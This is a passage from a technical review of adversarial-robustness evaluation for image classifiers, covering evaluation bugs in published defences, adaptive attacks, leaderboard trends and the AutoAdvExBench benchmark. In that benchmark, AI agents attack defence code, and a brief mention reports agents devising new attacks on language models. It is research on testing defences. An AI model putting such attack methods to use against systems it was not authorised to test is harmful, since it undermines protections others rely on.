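3. Train a new final layer to separate the two groups of copies without a single error. If this is impossible, skip the picture.
4. Run the attack on the new classifier, starting from the original picture.

The original picture belongs to the inner group, so every copy at the limit is an adversarial example that the attacker is allowed to use. An attack that finds none has failed, however strong the defence is. Zimmermann and colleagues require a 95% success rate to pass. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, because the test is too easy to be informative if random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack.

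Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. In the most extreme case, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of pictures because a coding fault let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. After they fixed the fault and ran the attack for more steps, it passed the test with a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

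Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack worked, but its users had given it the model's predictions instead of the correct labels, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. So although an attack needs to pass, passing does not prove that it is strong enough. A failure proves that the attack cannot be used to distinguish a weak defence from a strong one, but not that the defence is weak.

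On the ensemble defence, the attack found the planted examples only 60% of the time. Because it often failed when success was possible, its failures on the real defence were poor evidence of robustness.

### From 61.8% to 10.9%

Zhang and colleagues then built an adaptive attack in stages. These are their results for 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, corrected after a coding error in the first version.

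| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with more steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging over random draws | 27.5% |
| Full attack | 10.9% |

More steps helped the attack make progress on an uneven loss surface. Plain PGD beating AutoAttack is a bad sign, though this also happened with DiffPure, probably because random noise interferes with AutoAttack's automatic step-size adjustment.

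The attacker designs the adversarial picture on the copy and then shows it to the real defence. Removing CrossMax from the copy lowered the real defence's accuracy by another 21.4 points, the largest drop in the table. Without CrossMax, the gradient no longer depends on which layer is in second place, so the attack can target all the layers together. Such pictures still fool the real defence, although CrossMax had made them harder to find. In the example above, if all three layers score "car" highest, every car score is zero after step 1. Zero is the highest value CrossMax can give, so "car" wins unless there is a tie.

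Averaging over random draws removed much of the noise from the gradient and lowered accuracy by another 5.1 points. The gain may have been modest because Fort and Lakshminarayanan's evaluation had already averaged over draws and the noise was not the main obstacle. The full attack, which also refines each image through repeated restarts, lowered accuracy by the final 16.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the complete sequence lowered accuracy from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6%.

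Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, accepted that the defence has "some vulnerability" but objected that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a quick demonstration version. Fort attacked a stronger model that combines predictions from 54 layers, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That is less than half of the 48.16% in the original paper and well below the adversarially trained leader's 42.67%. A different attack might lower it further.

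Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as an error. In a lecture at EPFL, he showed two attacked pictures and a short list of classes to choose from. Like the model, the audience mostly saw a road in a picture that was originally of a house, and a mountain in one that was originally of the sea. If a change within the budget alters what a picture shows, the model is right to change its answer. This would contradict the benchmark's assumption that no change of 8/255 can do so. But two pictures with a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence of how often this happens. Adversarially trained networks keep much higher accuracy under the same budget, so ambiguous pictures cannot explain most of the defence's fall in accuracy.

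### Recognisable gradients without robustness

The gradients were still as recognisable as before, which cast doubt on the hypothesis that linked them to robustness. Earlier research had mostly shown that robust networks tend to have such gradients, but other networks may have them too. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. Adversarially trained networks were already known to have them. Noise alone may also produce them, and the ensemble defence adds a lot of noise.

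Some evidence supports the converse. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, and these networks became significantly more robust. But this does not make the match between gradients and human perception a reliable measure of robustness. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the match improved as networks became more robust, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined. A network whose gradients match human perception closely can therefore be less robust than one whose gradients match it less well.

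Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments contain a more direct counterexample. They took seven ordinary, undefended ImageNet classifiers and searched for an image change built up from layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, adding noise and random shifts during the search. This produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Ordinary classifiers have almost no robustness at the usual budgets, so the recognisable pictures must have come from how the search was set up. The defence builds similar ingredients into the classifier. Each pixel of its 4 by 4 copy of the image corresponds to a block of 64 pixels in the original, so gradients through that copy tend to change whole patches together, and these changes look more like drawing than noise.

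The size of the changes also matters. Producing a recognisable apple over 400 gradient steps, with changes of up to half the colour range, shows that one way to get the model to answer "apple" is to make the image look like an apple. Robustness at 8/255 requires that no change within that much smaller limit, including one that looks like noise, causes a misclassification. If CrossMax and the random noise hide such small changes from a gradient attack, the attack may find only the meaningful ones, and the pictures will look reassuring for the same reason that the AutoAttack score did.

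Zhang and colleagues do not dispute that attacks on the model resemble the target class, so both sides accept that the method can show what a classifier has learned about a class. The multi-resolution search also produces attacks that transfer well to other models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used an open version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to change a photograph of a turtle by up to 30/255. The 2024 chatbots GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus then described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. Both sides' attacks leave the defended model with some accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas an undefended network would have practically none.

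### Oscillating neurons in 2026

Robustness without adversarial training is still attractive because generating attacks during training takes so much computation. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reported 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Their network uses oscillators in place of ordinary neurons. Each oscillator is a point on a circle that starts at a random angle. Over several steps, the input and the neighbouring oscillators pull it round the circle, which should keep a disturbance in one place from growing. Before learning the classes, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another.

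Habibi and colleagues report more checks than many earlier teams did:

- **Averaging over randomness.** The main result uses AutoAttack with 20 random draws per step.
- **Longer attacks.** PGD leaves 79.80% after 10 steps and 76.10% after 100.
- **An attack without gradients.** Square Attack leaves 81.81%. It is weaker than AutoAttack here, as it should be when gradients are useful.
- **A transfer attack.** Adversarial pictures made on an ordinary ResNet-50 leave 70.59%.

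The transfer result contradicts the headline figure. An attack made without access to the defended network lowers accuracy 6 points further than AutoAttack does with full access, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the score. The transfer result also weakens their claim that the prediction training adds 11.65 points. An oscillator network without that training scored 64.98% under AutoAttack, so taking the lowest figure for each network leaves a gain of at most 5.6 points.

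The oscillator network's reported 76.63% gives it a claimed lead of 5.34 points over DiffPure's 71.29%. But the DiffPure figure dates from 2022, and better attacks have since cut it to about 46%. The oscillator network has not yet faced attacks of that kind, so the comparison mostly shows how both defences perform on a test known to be weak for randomised models.

Habibi and colleagues do not report a loss-surface plot, a unit test of their attack, or an attack on a copy with the suspect part removed. These checks would be especially useful because randomness does not seem to be the main source of the score. A version with fixed starting angles scored 76.81%, so any masking would have to come from the oscillators. The standard four-attack AutoAttack would also be suitable for the fixed-angle model.

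When the oscillators move on a sphere in four dimensions instead of a circle, accuracy on clean images rises from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the circle forces the oscillators to agree so closely that an attacker cannot push them separately, which would be real robustness. The circle may instead only make the gradient harder to follow, which would be masking. Testing the circular network on adversarial images made on the four-dimensional one, where the attack plainly works, would help to decide between these explanations.

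## Errors in evaluation code: Sabre and a mistaken attack

An attack can fail because the defence makes adversarial examples hard to find or because one line of the test code is wrong, and both failures produce the same high score. In 2024, a coding error of this kind gave a high score to Sabre, a preprocessing defence published at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. Later that year, the first published attack on the ensemble defence contained an error that made the defence look weaker than it was.

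### Impossible scores

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) filters an input and reconstructs it before it reaches the classifier. Its spectral filter separates an image's broad shapes from its fine detail so that it can weaken the parts most likely to carry a perturbation. Diallo and Patras intended the defense to work even against an attacker with complete knowledge of the model.

Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out two impossible results in the Sabre paper. The first is an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. As with the error-correcting-code defence of 2020, that budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can get more than about one in ten right.

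The second is that Sabre scored 83% on unaltered pictures and 94% under attack. An attacker is always allowed to leave a picture unchanged, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy. Diallo and Patras replied that their defence removes noise from the input, which improves accuracy. Carlini answers that doing nothing would then be a stronger attack than the ones they used.

Readers could have spotted both problems from the paper's figures without running any code. The figures show that the attack was weak, but not why.

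### One line at a time

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the scores to a misuse of BPDA, which uses the real preprocessing in the forward pass and a substitute in the backward pass. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, so it did not need BPDA, but the evaluation code wrapped the whole filter in it. The code gives the wrapper no substitute function, so the backward pass presumably treated the filter as if it did nothing.

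That works for a step that returns nearly the same picture. But a filter can remove exactly the change that the attack makes. Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels, a and b, with their average, and the classifier multiplies the first result by 3 and subtracts the second:

> score = 3 × (a + b)/2 − (a + b)/2 = a + b

To lower the score, the attacker should darken both pixels. An attacker who ignores the filter uses the classifier's weights, 3 and −1, and so darkens a and brightens b by the same amount. This leaves the average unchanged, so the score doesn't change either. More steps don't help, because each one repeats the mistake.

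Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper from that one line of the developers' own attack code. BPDA is the standard remedy for masked gradients, but here it was masking the filter's true gradient. Without the wrapper, the attack could use that gradient, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras told Carlini that their first code release had been incomplete. The new release included a rounding step that the paper does not mention. How coarsely the code rounds depends on a setting called "eps", apparently the perturbation budget. At 8/255, it rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, it rounds them to 0 or 1, black or white. If eps is the budget, the defence is adjusted in advance to the size of the attack, which a developer would have to guess in real use.

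Rounding gives a gradient attack little or no gradient to use, so this time the attack needed BPDA, which the new code did not use. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding step alone, again by changing one line. The attack then used the filter's true gradient and ignored the rounding in the backward pass, and Carlini reports that robust accuracy fell below baseline levels.

According to Carlini, the developers said they had left such details out of the paper for lack of space and because they were not fundamental to the method. He objects that if the defence is secure only with the rounding step, the paper should have described it, and if the step is unnecessary, the defence is insecure. Either way, the published description was not enough for others to build the version the developers were now defending.

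They then said that the defence needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask for the code or a description, and asked the conference's program chairs for help. He received neither the code nor a description, and published his findings on 6 May 2024. About three weeks later, the developers sent him a patch of roughly 300 lines, which included more changes that the paper did not describe. Carlini commented out one line during the attack, and robust accuracy went back to 0%.

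Researchers can legitimately leave out part of a defence while designing an attack, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed CrossMax, provided that the final images fool the complete defence.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

Carlini also co-wrote *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which came out in November 2024. Its first version reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the ensemble defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort found that the attack had broken the rules of the test.

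The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds to refine each picture. Within a round, the code worked correctly and pulled back any pixel that had moved more than 8/255 from the round's starting picture. But from the second round on, the starting picture was the output of the previous round, when it should have been the original photograph. A pixel with a value of 100 could therefore reach 108 in the first round. The second round treated 108 as the original value and let the pixel rise to 116, and the third let it rise to 124. After k rounds:

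> largest possible change = k × 8/255

Twenty rounds allow a change of up to 160/255. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. In one picture he published, the change reached about 83/255 and was plainly visible.

By the sixteenth round, the perturbation limit was 128/255, which is enough to turn any photograph plain grey, so a score near zero was not evidence against this defence in particular.

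Fort found the problem while trying to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the total change. His results did not match, so he looked through the attackers' private code repository. Jie Zhang, the paper's first author, confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later. The corrected attack still removed most of the defence's measured robustness, so the paper's main conclusion still held.

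### Checking the saved pictures

A check inside the PGD function would not have caught this error, because it would have compared each picture with the same wrong starting point. A separate script avoids the problem if it shares no code with the attack. The attack saves its finished pictures, and the script then does three things:

1. Load the saved pictures and, independently, the original test pictures.
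2. Find the largest change to any pixel in each picture, and reject the picture if that change is over the budget.
3. Run the remaining pictures through a fresh copy of the complete defence and count the errors.

If the pictures are stored as ordinary 8-bit files without lossy compression, the second step compares whole numbers and checks that no value differs by more than 8. The script would have rejected pictures from the second round of the faulty attack. Fink and colleagues' check on the CERN signals worked similarly.

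The same script would not have detected a problem in Sabre's evaluation. A budget violation makes a defence look weaker than it is, and anyone can detect it by checking the finished pictures. The attack used to test Sabre could have stayed within its budget on every picture and still missed the changes that fool the model. Testers therefore need other checks for a failed search, such as Zimmermann and colleagues' planted adversarial examples. Trying the grey square and the unaltered picture as attacks takes almost no computation, and either would have exposed a problem in Sabre's evaluation.

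### How such errors get through review

Carlini describes an S&P case from before Sabre, a 2023 paper in which an attacker who could change every pixel by 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, succeeded only about 30% of the time. With a budget of 1, an attacker can replace any picture with any other. The same paper claims robustness to an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of an image, which in MNIST usually contains the whole digit.

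Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, guesses that people do not realise how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples, so an extraordinary claim does not make them suspicious enough to call in an expert. He also says that the volunteer reviewers either lacked the knowledge to do the job properly or had too much work.

The second error, in the attack, came from a team that included some of the most experienced people in the field. They may have had less reason to doubt their result because a proper attack on a new defence usually reduces accuracy to near zero. Fort, who had designed the defence and so had a strong reason to look harder, found the error within three weeks of the paper's appearance.

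Most published defences have no such motivated critic. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers typically do not regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Attack papers tend to break eight or more defences at once, so years may pass before anyone retests an ordinary flawed defence.

Running the code is also hard. Carlini and colleagues collected 211 varied papers that proposed defences and came with public code. After a few hours on each, they could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, so they do not show that the papers were wrong. But a reviewer with many other papers to read will rarely get as far as testing the attack.

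### Re-evaluation by AI agents

The AutoAdvExBench benchmark tests whether AI agents can take over this work. An agent receives a defence's source code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of the pictures. The budget is the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The score depends only on how the defence classifies the returned pictures, not on the agent's description of its attack.

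The benchmark has two parts. One consists of 51 implementations of defences from the 46 papers, with all the disorder of real research code. The other has 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, whose designers rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse. An agent breaks a defence if it brings accuracy below half of the accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the version presented at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, Carlini and colleagues report these success rates for two of Anthropic's language models and for their strongest combination of agents:

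| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models score nearly the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. Exercise scores therefore poorly predict how useful an agent would be to a reviewer.

In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each stage. Most of the failures came before the agent attempted an attack. It got 31 defences running in a form that an attack could use and made 22 of those differentiable. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11.

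Some of the agents' mistakes resemble the human ones. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the agent made one up that returned the sum of the input pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. The models also kept calling functions that do not exist in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so none of them broke any of the 16 defences written for it.

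The success rates do not directly measure how many published scores are overestimates. An agent gets credit for halving a defence's accuracy even if the developers had honestly reported a low figure. Carlini and colleagues also warn that some of their implementations may be simplified or badly tuned, so a successful attack may not work on the original defence. And a defence may remain unbroken only because its code is hard to run.

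Automated attacks are older than these agents. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao et al., 2021) presents a program that searches through combinations of known attack components. On 10 of 23 defences it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 13 it did about as well, typically in half the time. Such a search can only combine components that people have given it, whereas an agent can also read and rewrite the defence's code.

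Coding agents have improved a great deal since Opus 4, so the 37% is probably out of date, but there appear to be no published AutoAdvExBench results with 2026 models. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents with a library of more than 30 earlier attack methods devised new ones that worked better. For image defences, the published evidence supports using agents to look for successful attacks, with a separate script to check the images they produce. It does not support treating a defence as robust because an agent failed to break it.

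## Leaderboard gains from adversarial training

Most of the defences described so far lost much of their measured robustness under well-designed attacks. Adversarially trained networks have kept far more of theirs. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017 now has a robust accuracy of 44%, about three points below the figure first reported. Later networks trained on the same principle have reached almost 74%.

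### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each picture. With θ for the weights and the other symbols as before:

> minimise over θ: the sum over training pairs (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

This is a min–max problem in which the attacker searches for a damaging δ (the inner maximum) and the developer searches for good weights (the outer minimum). Developers can't solve the inner problem exactly, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD on each batch of images. They then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images and repeat the attack on the updated network. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times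 as much computation. Singh and colleagues used only two steps of APGD per batch for their ImageNet networks.

A small example shows how the inner maximum affects a classifier. Suppose the classifier adds up weighted pixel values and is right when the total is positive. One pixel has the value 0.5, and a hundred fainter pixels have the value 0.02 each. If only the single pixel counts, with a weight of 1, the total is 0.5. If only the faint pixels count, each with a weight of 1, the total is 2, so relying on them helps in ordinary training. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.03 lowers the first total only to 0.47, and the second to −1. Adversarial training therefore moves the weight to the single pixel. If the faint pixels do help tell the classes apart, the classifier loses some accuracy on clean pictures as a result.

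The attacker can still use this classifier's gradient to find the right pixel, but changing that pixel doesn't do enough damage. An adversarially trained network likewise runs with no added filter or random choices, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient with the usual amount of computation. The training also needs useful gradients, because without them PGD would find no damaging pictures for the network to learn from.

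That is not guaranteed, because training minimizes the loss against one particular attack, and a network can achieve a low loss by making that attack fail. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods with a testing toolkit, cites a 2025 study by Li, Liang and colleagues of TRADES, a popular variant that balances the loss on clean pictures against the loss on attacked ones. They found that TRADES masks gradients under some settings of batch size, learning rate and the balance between the two losses. Adversarially trained networks therefore need to be tested with a careful attack, like any other network.

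### The course of the scores

The table tracks the best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for perturbations of up to 8/255. Each score is the percentage of images classified correctly, taking the lowest result from any attack. The numbers in a network's name are its depth and width.

| Year | Network | Extra training pictures | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
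| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

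Robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points. Higher accuracy on clean images accounts for 6.5 of those points. The other 23.1 come from the share of images that the network classifies correctly when clean but incorrectly after an attack, which fell from 43.1% to 20.0%.

The list also helps separate the causes of these gains. A 2022 entry with the 2018 architecture and no extra images reached 58.04%, so better training methods alone added about 14 points. More data also helped a lot. The 2020 leader scored almost nine points higher than a network of the same size that the same team trained without extra images, which reached 57.14%. Later teams used generated images instead, and the choice of generator seems to matter more than the number of images. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 reached 66.10%, while the 2023 network reached 70.69% with half as many from a newer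 diffusion model.

Progress has slowed. The best score rose by 22.5 points between 2018 and 2021 and by about 7 between 2021 and 2024. The 2024 network was still first in an April 2026 copy of the list.

Scores on ImageNet started rising later. Singh and colleagues reached 56.3% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 with a large network in 2023, 2.8 points above earlier work. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) then reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. ImageNet's budget is half of CIFAR-10's and its images are much larger, so similar percentages on the two benchmarks do not mean that they are equally close to being solved.

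Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the CIFAR-10 leader, fitted curves that relate robust accuracy to network size and to the amount and quality of training data (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). The curves level off at about 90%, and getting much beyond 74% by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. They also tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some changes within 8/255 had produced images that no longer matched their labels.

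RobustBench's maintainers chose the budget on the assumption that perturbations within it would not change a picture's correct label. If the estimated 90% ceiling is right, 10 of the 26 points that the leading network still loses may come from pictures on which a person would also give the "wrong" answer. Ambiguous pictures would not explain the other 16 or so points. Fort raised the same objection about the attacks on the ensemble defence, with two pictures as evidence. The evidence here is better but still thin, and the ceiling is extrapolated from networks that score far below it.

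### How the scores fare under other attacks

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the AutoAttack score and the lowest score from any attack differ by more than 0.2 points for only five of the 98 defended networks. One is the k-Winners-Take-All network, and the other four combine an adversarially trained network with another component. For plain adversarially trained networks, the largest recorded difference is 0.13 points. Attacks have improved since AutoAttack appeared in 2020, but MALT, a 2024 attack, lowered the leading network's score on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

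An equal pair of scores may just mean that nobody has tried anything else on that network. It is therefore worth asking how close the attacks in AutoAttack come to the best that is possible. Cinà and colleagues, who found that one attack can work well in one software library and badly in another, built a framework called AttackBench to measure this. It works as follows:

1. Run each attack on the same nine networks, some robust and some not, with the same limit on the number of passes forwards and backwards.
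2. For each picture, keep the smallest successful change the attack found at any point in its run. Many libraries return whatever the attack had at its last step, which may be worse.
3. Plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, from zero upwards.
4. Combine all the attacks into one curve that shows the lowest accuracy any of them achieved at each budget.
5. Measure the area between an attack's own curve and the combined one, and rescale it so that a score of 1 means the two are indistinguishable.

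If the best attack fools a network with a change of 4/255 and another attack needs 6/255 for the same picture, the second attack loses credit at every budget in between. A test at 8/255 alone would rate them equal. Cinà and colleagues call the resulting score optimality and average it over the nine networks.

APGD, which supplies two of AutoAttack's four parts, was among the four attacks that consistently came closest to the combined curve on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It takes more computation than PDPGD, another of the four. VFGA ran very quickly because it stops early, but it was much less effective on more complex networks. Differences between library versions of the same attack often came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some versions crashed on certain inputs or mishandled the class labels.

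This supports the leaderboard scores of plain networks, because no other attack in a large collection did much better than a good version of APGD. But the combined curve only shows the best results from the attacks tested. If a defence makes all of them fail for the same reason, they all look close to optimal. AttackBench can show that an attack is weaker than its rivals, but not that the best of them has found the true worst case.

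### MeanSparse and other additions to a trained network

Adversarial training takes so much computation that it is tempting to improve a finished network instead. *MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues, does this by changing the values that pass between a network's layers. For each internal feature, it uses the average value μ and a threshold T:

> output = μ if the value lies within T of μ; otherwise the value itself

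MeanSparse replaces a feature's value with the feature's average when the two differ by less than a set threshold. If the average is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.2, a value of 2.15 becomes 2.0, and it still becomes 2.0 if an attacker shifts it to 2.05. Amini and colleagues argue that these small variations contribute little to correct answers but a good deal to successful attacks. Removing them raised the AutoAttack scores of the strongest networks on RobustBench, and for a time MeanSparse ranked first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28%.

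Inside the band around the average, the output is constant and the gradient is zero, so this is another form of rounding. It can also enlarge an attacker's change. Moving the feature from 2.19 to 2.21 makes the output jump from 2.0 to 2.21.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged that the operation masks gradients, and they tested it with Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and with an adaptive attack they designed. Square Attack could easily miss a masking effect of two or three points, since it left accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' network about 9 points higher than gradient-based attacks did. Amini and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than those at the top of the leaderboard, and their paper does not describe a substitute gradient for the constant band.

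BPDA supplies such a substitute. RobustBench now lists results for MeanSparse from both versions of APGD combined with BPDA. The table compares these results with the same networks' scores before MeanSparse was added. The last row shows a similar case, a network with an added neural ODE block, which transforms the features according to a differential equation.

| Addition | Images | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
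|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

In all four cases, the addition seemed to help under AutoAttack but actually made the network slightly worse. The comparison is fair to MeanSparse because a network without the operation has no step that needs a substitute gradient. For that network, APGD with BPDA is the same as APGD, which AutoAttack already includes. The neural ODE block didn't require a substitute gradient. It was enough to run APGD on the original network and test the extended network on the resulting images.

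The first version of the MeanSparse paper also reported a gain on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 59.64%, and a later version raised the second figure to 62.12%. On CIFAR images, BPDA lowered MeanSparse's scores by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A drop of that size on ImageNet would cancel most or all of the later version's 2.56-point gain.

These differences are small compared with the collapse of Sabre or the ensemble defence. But the top leaderboard results now improve by one to three points at a time, so masking of that size can change which model ranks first. Other papers also still use the AutoAttack figure. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 75.28%.

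### Robustness to other perturbations

A network trained to resist changes of 4/255 per value has not been trained against an attacker who changes a few values by a lot. To measure how much protection carries over, Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet networks against ℓ∞ attacks only, then ran AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can push 75 of the 150,528 values from one end of the scale to the other.

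The table starts from a plain ConvNeXt-T and adds one improvement at a time. The last row also replaces the stem, the network's first stage, with the convolutional version described earlier. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training of the ConvNeXt-T | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights, light augmentation | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
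| Starting from an ordinary trained network | 69.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 |
| With heavy augmentation as well | 71.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| With 300 passes through the data instead of 50 | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| All of these and a convolutional stem | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |

Heavy augmentation raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points under ℓ2 and 4.0 under ℓ1. The convolutional stem raised ℓ∞ accuracy by only 0.9 points, but it added about 10 points under each of the other norms. An ℓ∞ leaderboard would show steady progress without showing these effects under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

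Heavy augmentation raised accuracy by about 5 points under all three norms when the network already had the convolutional stem, so it is not harmful in itself. Singh and colleagues found that the stem also helped two other architectures. These results suggest that an ℓ∞ gain usually comes with some robustness to other norms, but its size is a poor guide to how much that robustness changes, and sometimes even to whether it rises or falls.

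Training at very large scale seems to improve robustness across attack types, including those not used in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that its networks, also trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, beat the previous best ℓ2 and ℓ1 results for such networks by about 14% and 13%.

Talluri tried to measure how much weakness testing under a single norm misses, using ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. On average, a network's worst score under any norm was 23.5 points below its ℓ∞ score, and its mean score over the norms was 12.3 points below. The four networks Talluri examined in more detail were all weakest under ℓ1.

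That agrees in direction with Singh and colleagues' results, but the 23.5 points are not a reliable estimate. The abstract reports 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section reports 11.2. Three of the ten networks are listed with accuracies that RobustBench reports for different networks. The attacks also differ between norms, and the paper does not explain how it combines ℓ∞ budgets ranging from 0.01 to 0.3.

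Even in a careful version of this test, the result would depend on the budgets the tester picks, because no rule converts a budget in one norm into an equivalent budget in another. The worst score over several norms, including ℓ∞, can never be higher than the ℓ∞ score, but the gap between them could range from zero, with a small enough ℓ1 budget, to the whole ℓ∞ score, with a large enough one.

Attacks without a norm, such as moving parts of a picture, are even harder to compare on a common scale. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each in *MultiRobustBench* (2023). According to Talluri's summary, average robustness had improved, but each network did worse than random guessing against the attack that hurt it most. The result's practical importance depends on the greatest strengths tested, since a strong enough change makes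 any picture unrecognisable. Even so, it rules out treating a high ℓ∞ score as a measure of general robustness.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on clean pictures, but seldom give an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel added it for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, these networks trail ordinary ones on clean pictures. Its middle column includes networks for which Bunzel had to use a related architecture as a stand-in, as happened for about half of them.

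| Benchmark | Behind the best ordinary classifier | Behind the same or a related architecture | Behind exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary classifier matters to someone choosing a system, but it mixes the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the effect of different architectures. The last column comes closer to isolating that loss, but probably understates it, because many of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on millions of extra images that the ordinary ones didn't have. For ImageNet, Bunzel also used the original published versions of the ordinary networks rather than later versions with improved training.

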